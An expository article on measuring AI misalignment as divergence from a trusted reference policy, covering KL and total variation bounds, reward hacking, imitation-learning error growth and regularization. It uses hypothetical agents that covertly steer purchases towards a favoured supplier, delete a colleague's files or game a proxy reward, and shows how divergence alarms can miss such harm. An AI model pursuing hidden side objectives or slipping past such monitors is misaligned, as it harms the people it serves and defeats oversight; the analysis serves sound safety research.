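# Action-level and outcome-level divergence as measures of AI misalignment

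## Four levels at which an AI system can be compared with a safe reference

In common use, an AI system is misaligned when it works towards something other than what its developers or users want. Intentions are hard to establish for software, but people can compare the system's behaviour with that of another system they already trust to do the same job safely. A system that pursues a goal of its own must somewhere behave differently from one that does not, and that difference can be measured without any claim about intent.

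An evaluator can compare an AI system with a safe reference at four levels: the words they write, the actions they take, the whole course of a task, and the changes they make in the world. Differences too small to notice at any one step can add up to a very different result, and an obvious difference in wording can have no effect that matters.

Looking only at results would avoid the choice of level, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. If every harmful or unwelcome result counts as evidence of misalignment, it becomes a catch-all explanation for failure and can no longer be tested. The paper also notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR classify unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misaligned whether or not harm follows.

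### Policies, side objectives and rewards

A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action, expressed as the probability of each available action in each situation. A reference policy is one that people trust to be safe and use as a comparison for another policy, though it may not be very capable. Papers also call it the base, safe or trusted policy. For language models, it is typically the model before a further round of training, according to *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025). *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever default policy an operator already knows to keep risk within bounds. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the reference policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

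A side objective is a goal that a system's behaviour advances in addition to, or at the expense of, its assigned task. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a clear example in which a research agent assigned to read papers starts writing and sending emails. Widening a task is not in itself a side objective. A coding agent assigned to fix a login bug is still doing that task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries.

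Much of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to raise a numerical score, the reward. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train on a proxy reward and hope it tracks the true reward, the score they would use if they could state it in full. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxies and reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained to raise the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

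Both parts of that definition are needed. The correlation requirement excludes cases where there was never a reasonable proxy to hack, such as training a system on the negative of the true reward, which would certainly lower the true reward. The threshold excludes policies that improve only a little on the reference, since these are merely disappointing.

A system can fall below the reference without doing harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define performance as detrimental when people get less value than they would if they deployed no agent at all. A new office assistant might do its job worse than the old one and still leave the office better off than no assistant would. It may then have hacked its reward under the first definition without doing any damage under the second. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below even the no-agent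 level without causing a catastrophe, so the paper grades damage by how far an agent undoes the benefits already present in the world, many of them the result of past human effort.

### One task at each level

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to collect printer prices from three suppliers and email a recommendation to the office manager. The reference is an older assistant that does this slowly and without favouring any supplier. The new assistant has a side objective of steering business towards one supplier, Alder. An evaluator could look for evidence of this objective at four levels.

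- Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, each with a probability. After Alder's name the new assistant writes "reliable" more often than the old one, which leans towards "adequate". It may also prefer "purchase" to "buy", for no reason connected with Alder.
- Actions are the steps that reach outside the model, such as opening a price list, writing to a supplier or sending the email. The new assistant is slightly more likely to ask Alder for a second quote.
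- A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, including what the suppliers wrote back. In some of the new assistant's runs, Alder sees a competitor's price and then submits a lower one. Each message in the exchange may look ordinary.
- Effects, or outcomes, are the features of the world, during or after the run, that someone has chosen to compare: who won the order, what the company paid, whether a confidential price left the building.

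Tokens and actions are often the same thing in the literature, since each token a chatbot produces can count as an action. They differ for an assistant with tools. Sending one email is a single action that takes hundreds of tokens, and two differently worded queries can fetch the same price list.

Whole trajectories are unwieldy, because the number of possible ones grows exponentially with the length of the run. A common summary is the occupancy measure, the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. Laidlaw and his co-authors define it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight:

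$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The bracket counts the visits to state *s* with action *a*, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. A policy's average reward is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its share. Any score that accumulates step by step therefore depends on the trajectories only through the occupancy measure, which doesn't capture the order of events unless the state contains a record of the past. For example, every share of time might be the same whether Alder saw the rival price before or after submitting its own.

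### Total variation and KL divergence

To say how far apart two policies are at any of these levels, one needs a distance between sets of probabilities. Write *P* for the probabilities under the policy being tested and *Q* for those under the reference. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any one event, which equals half the sum of all the individual differences:

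$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when nothing that happens under one ever happens under the other. If the new assistant recommends Alder in 60% of runs and the old one does in 50%, the total variation is 0.1 when we compare only whether each recommends Alder.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken under *P*:

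$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the KL is measured in nats, and for the 60% and 50% above it is 0.0201 nats. Cohen and his co-authors explain the KL through an observer who sees the actions and wonders which of the two policies is choosing them. If it is the policy under test, the KL is the amount of evidence for that answer that the observer can expect to receive. Swapping *P* and *Q* generally gives a different number. Here the policy under test always comes first.

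The two measures part company over rare events. Suppose the reference would never delete the company's accounts and the new policy does so in 1% of runs. Total variation registers 0.01; KL is infinite. For this reason Cohen and colleagues prefer KL as a safety constraint. What is impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL from it, while a limit on total variation leaves room for it. (The chi-squared divergence, built on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, is harsher still on rare events made common.)

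### From single steps to whole runs

Distances between action probabilities are easy to compute. As Prinster and colleagues observe, an agent can calculate exactly how likely each candidate policy is to take each action, even though it can't tell in advance how the world will respond. The remaining question is what these per-step distances imply about whole runs.

For KL the answer is exact. The probability of a trajectory is a product, which Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, write out: the probability of the starting state, and then, for every step, the policy's probability of the action times the world's probability of the next state. Both policies face the same world. In the ratio of the two products the world's factors cancel, and only the policies' factors remain. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and averaging over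 runs of the policy under test gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy under test, π₀ the reference, *h*ₜ everything that has happened before step *t*, and *T* the horizon (the number of steps in the run). The KL between trajectories is thus the horizon times the average KL per step. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses this identity with the roles of policy and world reversed. It holds the policy fixed and compares two models of the world, so the policy's factors cancel and the world models' factors remain.

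The average must be taken over the situations that the policy under test reaches. An evaluator who replays the old assistant's runs and checks what the new one would have done at each point learns nothing about folders that only the new one opens. The number of steps matters just as much, because a per-step figure means little until it is multiplied by that number. Cohen and his co-authors therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

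For language models, even the total KL has to be estimated, because the exact sum runs over infinitely many possible texts. The simple method is to sample texts from the model under test and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each text. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, even though the true KL never is. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position of each sampled text, and add these up. Their estimate is also right on average, and they prove that its variance is never larger than that of the simple method.

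Total variation has no such exact sum, but it can be bounded. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) shows that the distance between two occupancy measures can be up to 1/(1−γ) times the average distance per step, so small errors can grow with the horizon.

The divergence between two policies' effects can't exceed the divergence between their trajectories. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which applies to any description computed from a trajectory. For total variation, an outcome such as "Alder won the order" corresponds to the set of all trajectories that end that way, and the total variation between the trajectories is already the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any such set. The inequality also holds if chance affects the outcome after the run, as long as it works the same way for both policies.

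*ThinkSafe* (2026) gives a short argument for KL that covers any yes-or-no outcome. The trajectories fall into two groups, those where the event happens and those where it does not. The total KL is the sum of the KL between the two policies' probabilities of the event and a weighted average of the KL inside each group. The second term cannot be negative, so the first cannot exceed the total. Ke et al. prove the corresponding result for state-action occupancy measures, and for a family of divergences that includes both KL and total variation.

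By this inequality, two policies with nearly identical trajectories must agree on every outcome, including outcomes nobody thought to check. The converse does not hold, because two policies can produce the same checked outcomes through entirely different trajectories.

### Why a side objective requires deviation

For any goal, each complete run can be scored from 0 (it does nothing for the goal) to 1 (it serves the goal fully). The gain is the policy's average score minus the reference's. The evaluator does not need to know what the goal is.

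A lemma in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) limits this gain. The averages of a bounded score under two distributions differ by at most the score's range times the total variation between them. If scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from every score lowers both averages equally, so the gain does not change. Every score is then at most ½ in absolute value, so the gain is at most ½ times the sum of the differences |*P*(x) − *Q*(x)|, which is the total variation.

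Pinsker's inequality supplies the link to KL: total variation is at most the square root of half the KL. The *ThinkSafe* argument leads there as well. Apply the yes-or-no split to the set of trajectories that are at least as likely under *P* as under *Q*. The two policies' probabilities for that set differ by exactly the total variation, and a little calculus shows that the KL between two yes-or-no probabilities is at least twice the square of their difference. Altogether:

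$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(P_\pi,P_0)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_0)}$$

A total of 0.02 nats, or an average of 0.00002 nats per step over 1,000 steps, therefore limits the gain on every goal to 0.1. This bound is close to the best possible. Raising Alder's chances from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.1, requires 0.0201 nats even when only that outcome is measured. A gain of one half requires at least half a nat. So no policy can advance a side objective substantially further than the reference does while staying very close to the reference over the whole run.

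The guarantee covers only the gain over the reference, so if the old assistant already favoured Alder, the new one can do the same at zero divergence. The bound also grows with the range of the loss. On a loss that runs from 0 to 1,000, the same 0.02 nats would allow a difference of up to 100. For events that are rare under the reference, the true limit is much tighter than the formula's. If the reference causes some accident in one run per million, 0.02 nats can raise that to at most about 0.3% of runs, while the formula's limit is about 10%.

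The formula is also useful only for small divergences, because Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at 2 nats and total variation can never exceed 1. For larger divergences, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, in which total variation is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). This bound always stays below 1, but at 5.9 nats it is 0.9986, which excludes very little.

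### Why deviation is not enough

A policy can differ from the reference for many reasons unrelated to a side objective. The simplest is that it is better at the task, but it may also be less competent. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Under that definition, an inefficient, exploratory or failed attempt is still aligned.

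Alternatively, the policy may have settled on one of several equally good options. Ke and colleagues describe an expert driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If the split is even, a learner that always goes left diverges from the expert by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The learner drives no worse than the expert, even though this divergence is about 35 times the 0.02 nats discussed above.

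The following case shows how badly the size of a divergence can mislead. An agent works for 1,000 steps and at each step has a probability of 0.001 of deleting a colleague's files. The reference's probability is one in a million per step, and the two are otherwise alike. The deletion adds 0.001 × ln 1,000, or 0.0069 nats, to the KL divergence at each step, and the slightly lower probability of everything else subtracts 0.0010, leaving 0.0059. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for the whole run is 5.9 nats. The agent's chance of deleting files at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, against 0.1% for the reference.

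In the other case, an agent writes a report. At one point it always uses the word "purchase", which the reference uses there once in 1,000 times. This adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the action-level divergence but changes no outcome.

| | Rare deletion | Habitual synonym |
|---|---|---|
| KL at a step where the policies differ | 0.0059 nats | 6.9 nats |
| KL over the whole run | 5.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
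| Total variation between trajectories | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| KL between outcomes (files deleted or not) | 3.7 nats | 0 |
| Runs with a deletion, tested policy against reference | 63% against 0.1% | no difference |

Every measure taken on steps or trajectories ranks the harmless agent as the more deviant of the two. An alarm set at 6 nats per run would go off for the synonym and stay silent for the deletions. If the word came up ten times and the reference chose afresh each time, the harmless agent would be at 69 nats. Only the comparison of outcomes puts the cases in the right order, and it does so because someone thought to ask about deleted files. (The other 2.2 nats of the first agent's total concern how many deletions there were and when.)

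Estimates from single runs can also mislead. The first agent deletes nothing in 37% of its runs, and each of those runs has a log-ratio of about −1 nat, which makes the agent look less suspicious than the reference. Amini et al.'s step-by-step method gives 5.9 for every run, because it uses the probability of a deletion whether or not one occurs.

Using the plain probability ratio instead of its logarithm does not help either, because the deletion and the synonym are both 1,000 times as likely under the tested policy as under the reference. Prinster and his co-authors limit this ratio, but they choose the limit using a record of which of the reference's own actions violated a constraint. They weight each recorded violation by the ratio to estimate the new policy's risk. For the deletion, this gives 1,000 times one in a million, or 0.001 per step. For the synonym, it gives zero, so the record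 distinguishes two cases that the divergence could not. However, a reference that deletes files once in a million steps will usually leave a log with no deletions to weight.

### Comparing policies situation by situation

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and miss a large difference between two policies by pooling their actions across situations before comparing them. A policy assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, so the comparison has to hold the situation fixed. For language models, the usual practice is to compute the KL divergence for each prompt and then average over prompts.

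Suppose half of all loan applicants can afford the loan, and the reference officer approves 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The officer under test ignores affordability and approves 95% of applicants whose surnames fall in the first half of the alphabet and 5% of the others. If surnames are unrelated to affordability, both officers approve 50% overall, and the divergence between their pooled decisions is zero. Application by application, the officers behave alike on half the cases and almost oppositely on the other half, where the KL divergence is 2.65 nats, for an average of 1.3 nats per application. The overall approval rate is a description computed from the run, and the data-processing inequality allows such descriptions to match even when half the applicants get a very different chance of a loan.

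## Imitation learners: how small errors grow over a long task

In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying an expert. For example, a person might drive a car around a course while a computer records the camera images and the driver's steering. The computer then fits a policy that predicts the steering from the images. This is called behaviour cloning, and it is the simplest form of imitation learning. The expert serves as the reference policy, and the learner is the policy under test.

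Imitation learners are trained only to agree with the expert, so every deviation is an error rather than the pursuit of another objective. This makes them useful for studying how action-level divergence leads to different outcomes.

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a learner that steers a car in a video game and fails three or four times per lap. The failures start when the learner steers slightly differently from the human expert and the car drifts from the middle of the road. The camera then shows views that rarely occurred in training, so the learner makes worse choices and the car drifts further. A weak predictor or overfitting doesn't explain the failures, since a simple linear predictor is good enough for the task and the learner predicts the expert's steering almost as well on new recordings as on those it trained on. More recordings don't cure the failures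 either. All the recordings, including those held back for testing, come from the expert's driving, so they contain very few views from the edge of the road.

### A machine that never recovers

Suppose an imitation learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the steps of the expert's own runs. Each run has *T* steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. If each mistake added at most one unit, the limit would be *T*ε.

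The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. An expert and a learner started side by side pass through the same states until the learner's first mistake, so the probability of that mistake can be estimated from the expert's runs and is at most *T*ε over the whole run. After the mistake, the expert's runs can't be used to predict what the learner will do. At worst, the learner incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, or *T* in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives *T*²ε.

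A toy machine shows the effect. It starts in a good state that costs nothing, and at each step the learner makes a mistake with probability 0.01. The first mistake moves the machine into a bad state that costs 1 per step, from that step on and for good. The chance that the machine is in the bad state at step *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, so over 100 steps the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)\approx 37$$

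If the machine instead returned to the good state after every mistake, each mistake would add 1 to the total, and the expected total would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

| Steps in the run | Expected cost if every mistake is undone at once | Expected cost if the first mistake is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

If mistakes are permanent, making a short run ten times longer raises the cost about seventyfold. The cost grows more slowly for longer runs, but only because most of them have already gone wrong and the cost of each step is capped at 1.

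A learner can also reach the limit of *T*²ε. If it always errs at the first step and would agree with the expert at the other 99, its average error on the expert's runs is still 0.01, but its total loss when it acts on its own is the full 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own last prediction. The paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for an error rate of 0.01.

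The two versions of the machine differ only in what a mistake leads to, so all the action-level measures are the same for both. The total variation per step is 0.01. Even the total variation between whole trajectories is the same, 63%, because it is the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps. KL is infinite in both because the learner sometimes does what the expert never does.

### Recoverability and DAgger

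To put a number on that difference, write *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) for the expected total reward from step *t* onwards if the system takes action *a* in state *s* and the expert makes every later choice. (A cost is a negative reward.) The recoverability parameter is the most that any single wrong action can lose:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\big[\,Q_t(s,\pi_0(s))-Q_t(s,a)\,\big]_+$$

Here π₀ is the expert, and the plus sign means that an action better than the expert's counts as zero loss. The machine that repairs itself has a μ of 1, while the one whose bad state is permanent has a μ of 100 for a 100-step run, because even the expert can't get out of that state.

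Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is at most μ*T*ε, but ε must now be the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. In the driving game, a human could quickly steer back from the edge of the road, so a single slip should do little harm. The cloned learner fails anyway because its error rate is far higher near the edge than on the expert's runs.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a training method that brings down the error rate in the learner's own states. It works in rounds:

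1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself. In every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken, which the computer records but doesn't carry out.
3. The computer adds these corrections to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. After many repetitions, the designers keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

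The first few policies can be so poor that they reach states no later policy will visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert act part of the time in early rounds, although they found that it often works best to give the learned policy full control after the first round.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μ*T*, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one policy whose total loss is no more than the expert's plus μ*T*ε and a constant. Here ε is the error of the single policy that best fits all the collected data. As Bagnell puts it, either the copying problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies performs well. In the driving game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap, using the same number of expert examples as the cloned learner.

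DAgger can't help much where mistakes are permanent, because μ can then be as large as *T*, which makes the limit quadratic in *T* again. It also needs an expert who will label many states and a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes during training.

An evaluator can use the second step without training anything, by running the policy under test and checking at each step what the reference would have done. This averages disagreement over the situations the tested policy itself reaches, as the chain rule for KL requires, but it doesn't measure how much each disagreement matters.

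### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula for the value lost, the performance difference lemma, brings these pieces together. Write *J*(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, and *d*ₜ(*s*) for the probability that π is in state *s* at step *t*. Then

$$J(\pi_0)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_s d_t(s)\sum_a\big[\pi_0(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_t(s,a)$$

Each term has three factors:

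- *d*ₜ(*s*) is how often the policy under test reaches the state.
- π₀(*a*|*s*) − π(*a*|*s*) is how far the two policies' action probabilities differ there.
- *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is how much the choice matters. The differences in probability add up to zero in each state, so if every action there has the same *Q* they cancel and the state contributes nothing.

Ross and colleagues prove this by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. One policy might follow the learner for the first ten steps and the expert afterwards, while another follows the learner for eleven. The two can differ only at step eleven, and the difference in their value is exactly the lemma's term for that step. Over all the steps, these differences add up to the total difference in value between the expert and the learner. If the gap in *Q* is never more than μ, that total is at most μ*T*ε.

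For the permanent machine over 100 steps, the expected loss from the first step is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1, because the learner is certain to be in the good state, errs with probability 0.01, and adds 100 to the loss if it errs. By the last step, the learner is still in the good state in only 37% of runs and an error adds only 1, so the expected loss is 0.0037. The same 1% disagreement with the expert therefore causes about 270 times as much loss at the first step as at the last. Once the machine is in the bad state, the learner can disagree with the expert on every action without adding to the loss.

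This explains why a small difference in action probabilities can be disastrous if the policy often reaches the state and the result depends heavily on the choice. Even a large difference is harmless if the actions lead to equally good results, as with the driver who always passes an obstacle on the left.

The lemma holds for any reward, including one that scores a side objective. For the purchasing assistant from the previous section, the reward could be 1 if Alder wins the order and 0 otherwise. The formula, with its sign reversed, then gives the assistant's gain on that objective. A preference for the word "purchase" doesn't affect this gain, but a slight tendency to show Alder a competitor's price increases it in proportion to how often the assistant has such a price and how much seeing it improves Alder's chances.

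Action-level divergence gives only the second factor, and averaging it over the reference's runs also gets the first factor wrong. The third factor is usually the hardest to obtain, because an evaluator must decide which outcomes matter and then estimate how each action affects them.

### Counting the runs that contain a disagreement

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of behaviour cloning's problem with long tasks comes from averaging errors over steps. Researchers had long taken the quadratic result to mean that the method is bound to do badly on such tasks. Averaged over 100 steps, an error of 0.01 might mean one wrong action in every run, or 100 wrong actions in one run out of a hundred. In the first case, every run can go wrong from the start. In the second, 99 runs out of 100 are perfect, so the average loss can't exceed 1% of the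 total reward at stake.

If total reward over a run lies between 0 and *R*, the loss is at most *R* times the share of runs with at least one disagreement. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because their runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's therefore does not affect this bound.

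The measure they use for this is the Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectories. Its square is

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common, and it stays finite where KL is infinite. With a deterministic expert, the squared distance equals the share of runs with a disagreement, up to a constant factor. Foster and colleagues prove that

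$$J(\pi_0)-J(\pi)\le 4R\,D_H^2$$

The horizon doesn't appear explicitly in this limit, but the distance can still grow with the length of the run if the learner errs at a steady rate per step. A further result limits the distance for a learner trained to minimize the logarithmic loss, which is the logarithm of one over the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss when they train to predict the next token. With *n* expert runs and |Π| candidate policies, the squared distance is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/*n*, except with a small probability δ. With a million candidates, 10,000 expert runs and δ at 1%, the two results together limit the learner's loss of reward to about 1.5% of *R*, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

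This holds only if the expert is deterministic and one of the candidates matches it exactly. The range of the total reward and the number of candidates must also not grow with the length of the run. In practice, the condition on candidates means that one network should choose the actions at every step. If each step adds its own reward, so that *R* equals *T*, the limit grows in proportion to *T*. If the expert acts at random, the limit is looser, and in the worst case the number of expert runs needed grows with the square of the horizon.

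I would least like to rely on the exact-match condition for real experts. If even the best candidate has some per-step error ε, the loss can again be of order *RT*ε, which is Ross and Bagnell's rate when *R* equals *T*.

 

Bagnell calls the assumption of an exact match generally far too strict.

A learner can also do well without staying close to the expert. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second action can repair any first action. DAgger learns the repair from a few runs and performs as well as the expert, even if its first action looks little like the expert's. A learner that has only recordings must work out the complicated pattern, which takes far more data.

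They tested the theory on two standard tasks. In Walker2d, each action is a set of six continuous numbers that control the joints of a simulated stick figure walking to the right. In the Atari game Beamrider, the player sees the screen and picks one of nine actions. Each expert was a trained neural network, made deterministic by always taking its average or most likely action. The learner started from random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so an exact copy was possible. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards to keep the expert's total at about 1. As runs got longer, the learner's shortfall in reward hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider.

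On a third task, in which a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, which violates one of their conditions. The size of the expert network's weights rose with length, as expected if that explanation is right.

They also tested which measure best predicts performance, using snapshots from a training run on Walker2d with 500 expert runs of 500 steps each. When the learner trained on the logarithmic loss, both Hellinger distance and the loss on held-out expert data tracked its reward closely. When it trained on squared error, several snapshots had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rewards, while Hellinger distance still predicted the reward well. The result comes from one environment, but it fits the theory, because Hellinger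 distance compares whole runs, while held-out loss compares single steps along the expert's path.

### When actions are continuous

The Hellinger guarantee is useful only if the learner can often choose exactly the expert's action. This is feasible when the action is a word or a keystroke, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner that turns the wheel by 12.301 degrees where the expert turns it by 12.3 counts as disagreeing. If both policies are deterministic, every run will then contain a disagreement, so the squared distance will be 2 and the limit will be 8*R*, which is too large to rule out any outcome.

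In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner given *n* exact samples of a function that can't change too steeply can get within about 1/*n* of the right value. Its chance of missing the exact value, however, remains 100%. They therefore measure error by the size of the difference between actions, and ask whether small differences stay small.

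They give the learner conditions that look easy. The system is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge fades exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, they prove that for every learning method in a broad class, there is a system in which the error in use is at least of order 1.05^*T* times the error achievable on the expert's runs, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps. The class covers all methods that learn only from expert runs and return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with any randomness the same in every state.

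The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner can't tell apart. The state has two coordinates. Near the resting point, the experts' runs move along only one of them, and along that one both systems and both experts behave identically. Along the other coordinate, the learner has to choose a response strength, *a*, without evidence. Each step multiplies a small error there by 1 + μ + *a* in one system and by *a* − (1 − μ/4) in the other, where μ is a small positive constant unrelated to recoverability. The two multipliers differ by more than 2, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. Whatever *a* the learner chooses, errors grow exponentially in at least one system.

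Sending no commands would be safe in both systems. In the system with the multiplier 1 + μ + *a*, a link between the coordinates normally limits errors, and copying the expert's visible behaviour cancels that link. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained ordinary behaviour cloning on a system of this kind, the held-out loss fell during training, but performance worsened when the learned policy controlled the system. Over a long run, random commands did better than any learned policy.

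The performance difference lemma helps to explain this. It also holds with the two policies swapped, so that the states come from the expert's runs and *Q* is defined with the learner making every later choice. An evaluator can then measure the first two factors on the expert's runs, but the third depends on how well the learner recovers from its own deviations. In the unstable combination of learner and system, that factor grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining.

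The two results are compatible because they assume different things. Foster and colleagues assume that training can bring the trajectory-level Hellinger distance close to zero, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that it generally can't when the policy is deterministic and actions are continuous. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet errors there did not grow with the horizon. This is consistent with the exponential result, which concerns the worst system in a family rather than a typical walking robot.

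The exponential growth disappears if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states near its usual path. A learner that knows how the system works can also avoid it by using only policies that keep the system stable. Policies that change abruptly, use their memory of earlier steps or randomize differently in different states can avoid it in this particular construction. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that uses only the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

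In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) followed up with two remedies that roboticists already use. They treat stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability, since both describe whether the effects of a wrong action fade.

One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy observes the state, carries out a short sequence of actions, and only then observes the state again. If the system is stable when left alone, errors shrink during each sequence before the policy can respond to them and make them worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough sequences, the error when the policy is running is at most a constant times its error on the expert's runs, however long the task. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action doesn't give this protection.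 In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, carrying out slightly longer sequences raised the success rate sharply.

The other remedy changes the data. It works even if the system is unstable on its own, provided that the expert keeps it stable and that both the system and the expert are smooth. In some demonstrations, the computer adds random disturbances to the expert's actions as it carries them out, but records the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. When the learner trains on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, its error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this did about as well as DAgger without anyone having to observe the learner's own runs. Action chunking made performance much worse there, because the robot is unstable whenever the policy acts without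 new observations.

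## Insulin, traffic and pandemic simulations: comparing actions with comparing the states reached

An imitation learner only has to copy its reference policy. Most other systems are also trained to increase a reward, and their designers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This is called regularization. The penalty must be strong enough to prevent reward hacking but weak enough to let the system improve. Whether such a penalty exists can depend on whether the designers compare actions or the states reached.

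*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates the problem with comparing actions through the example of a car driving beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road. The car in training is rewarded for arriving quickly but not for staying on the road. A slightly higher chance of a sharp right turn barely alters the car's action probabilities, but it can send the car over the edge. If the designers penalize changes in action probabilities heavily enough to prevent this, the car can't learn to drive any faster either. They could instead penalize changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time spent in each state. A wrecked car spends the rest of the run in states that the reference policy never reaches, so the penalty for crashing is much larger than the penalty for driving slightly faster.

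The 2024 version compares KL penalties at the two levels in four simulations. The revised paper, *Correlated Proxies*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It adds the definition of reward hacking given earlier, a guarantee based on chi-squared divergence, and a language-model experiment.

### A small difference repeated for a hundred steps

Suppose an agent starts in a poor state that pays nothing. At each step it can stay or leave for a good state, which pays 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on all the steps add up to 100, so a run is in effect about 100 steps long. If the agent leaves with probability *p* at each step, its return (the discounted average reward) is

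$$J=\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The reference policy leaves the poor state with probability 0.1 at each step and gets a return of 0.91. A sluggish policy leaves with probability 0.001 and gets 0.09. The KL divergence between them at any one step in the poor state is only 0.10 nats, because both usually stay. The best policy leaves at once, so its divergence from the reference in that state is 2.3 nats. This is 23 times the divergence of the sluggish policy, even though the sluggish policy loses nine tenths of the reference's return.

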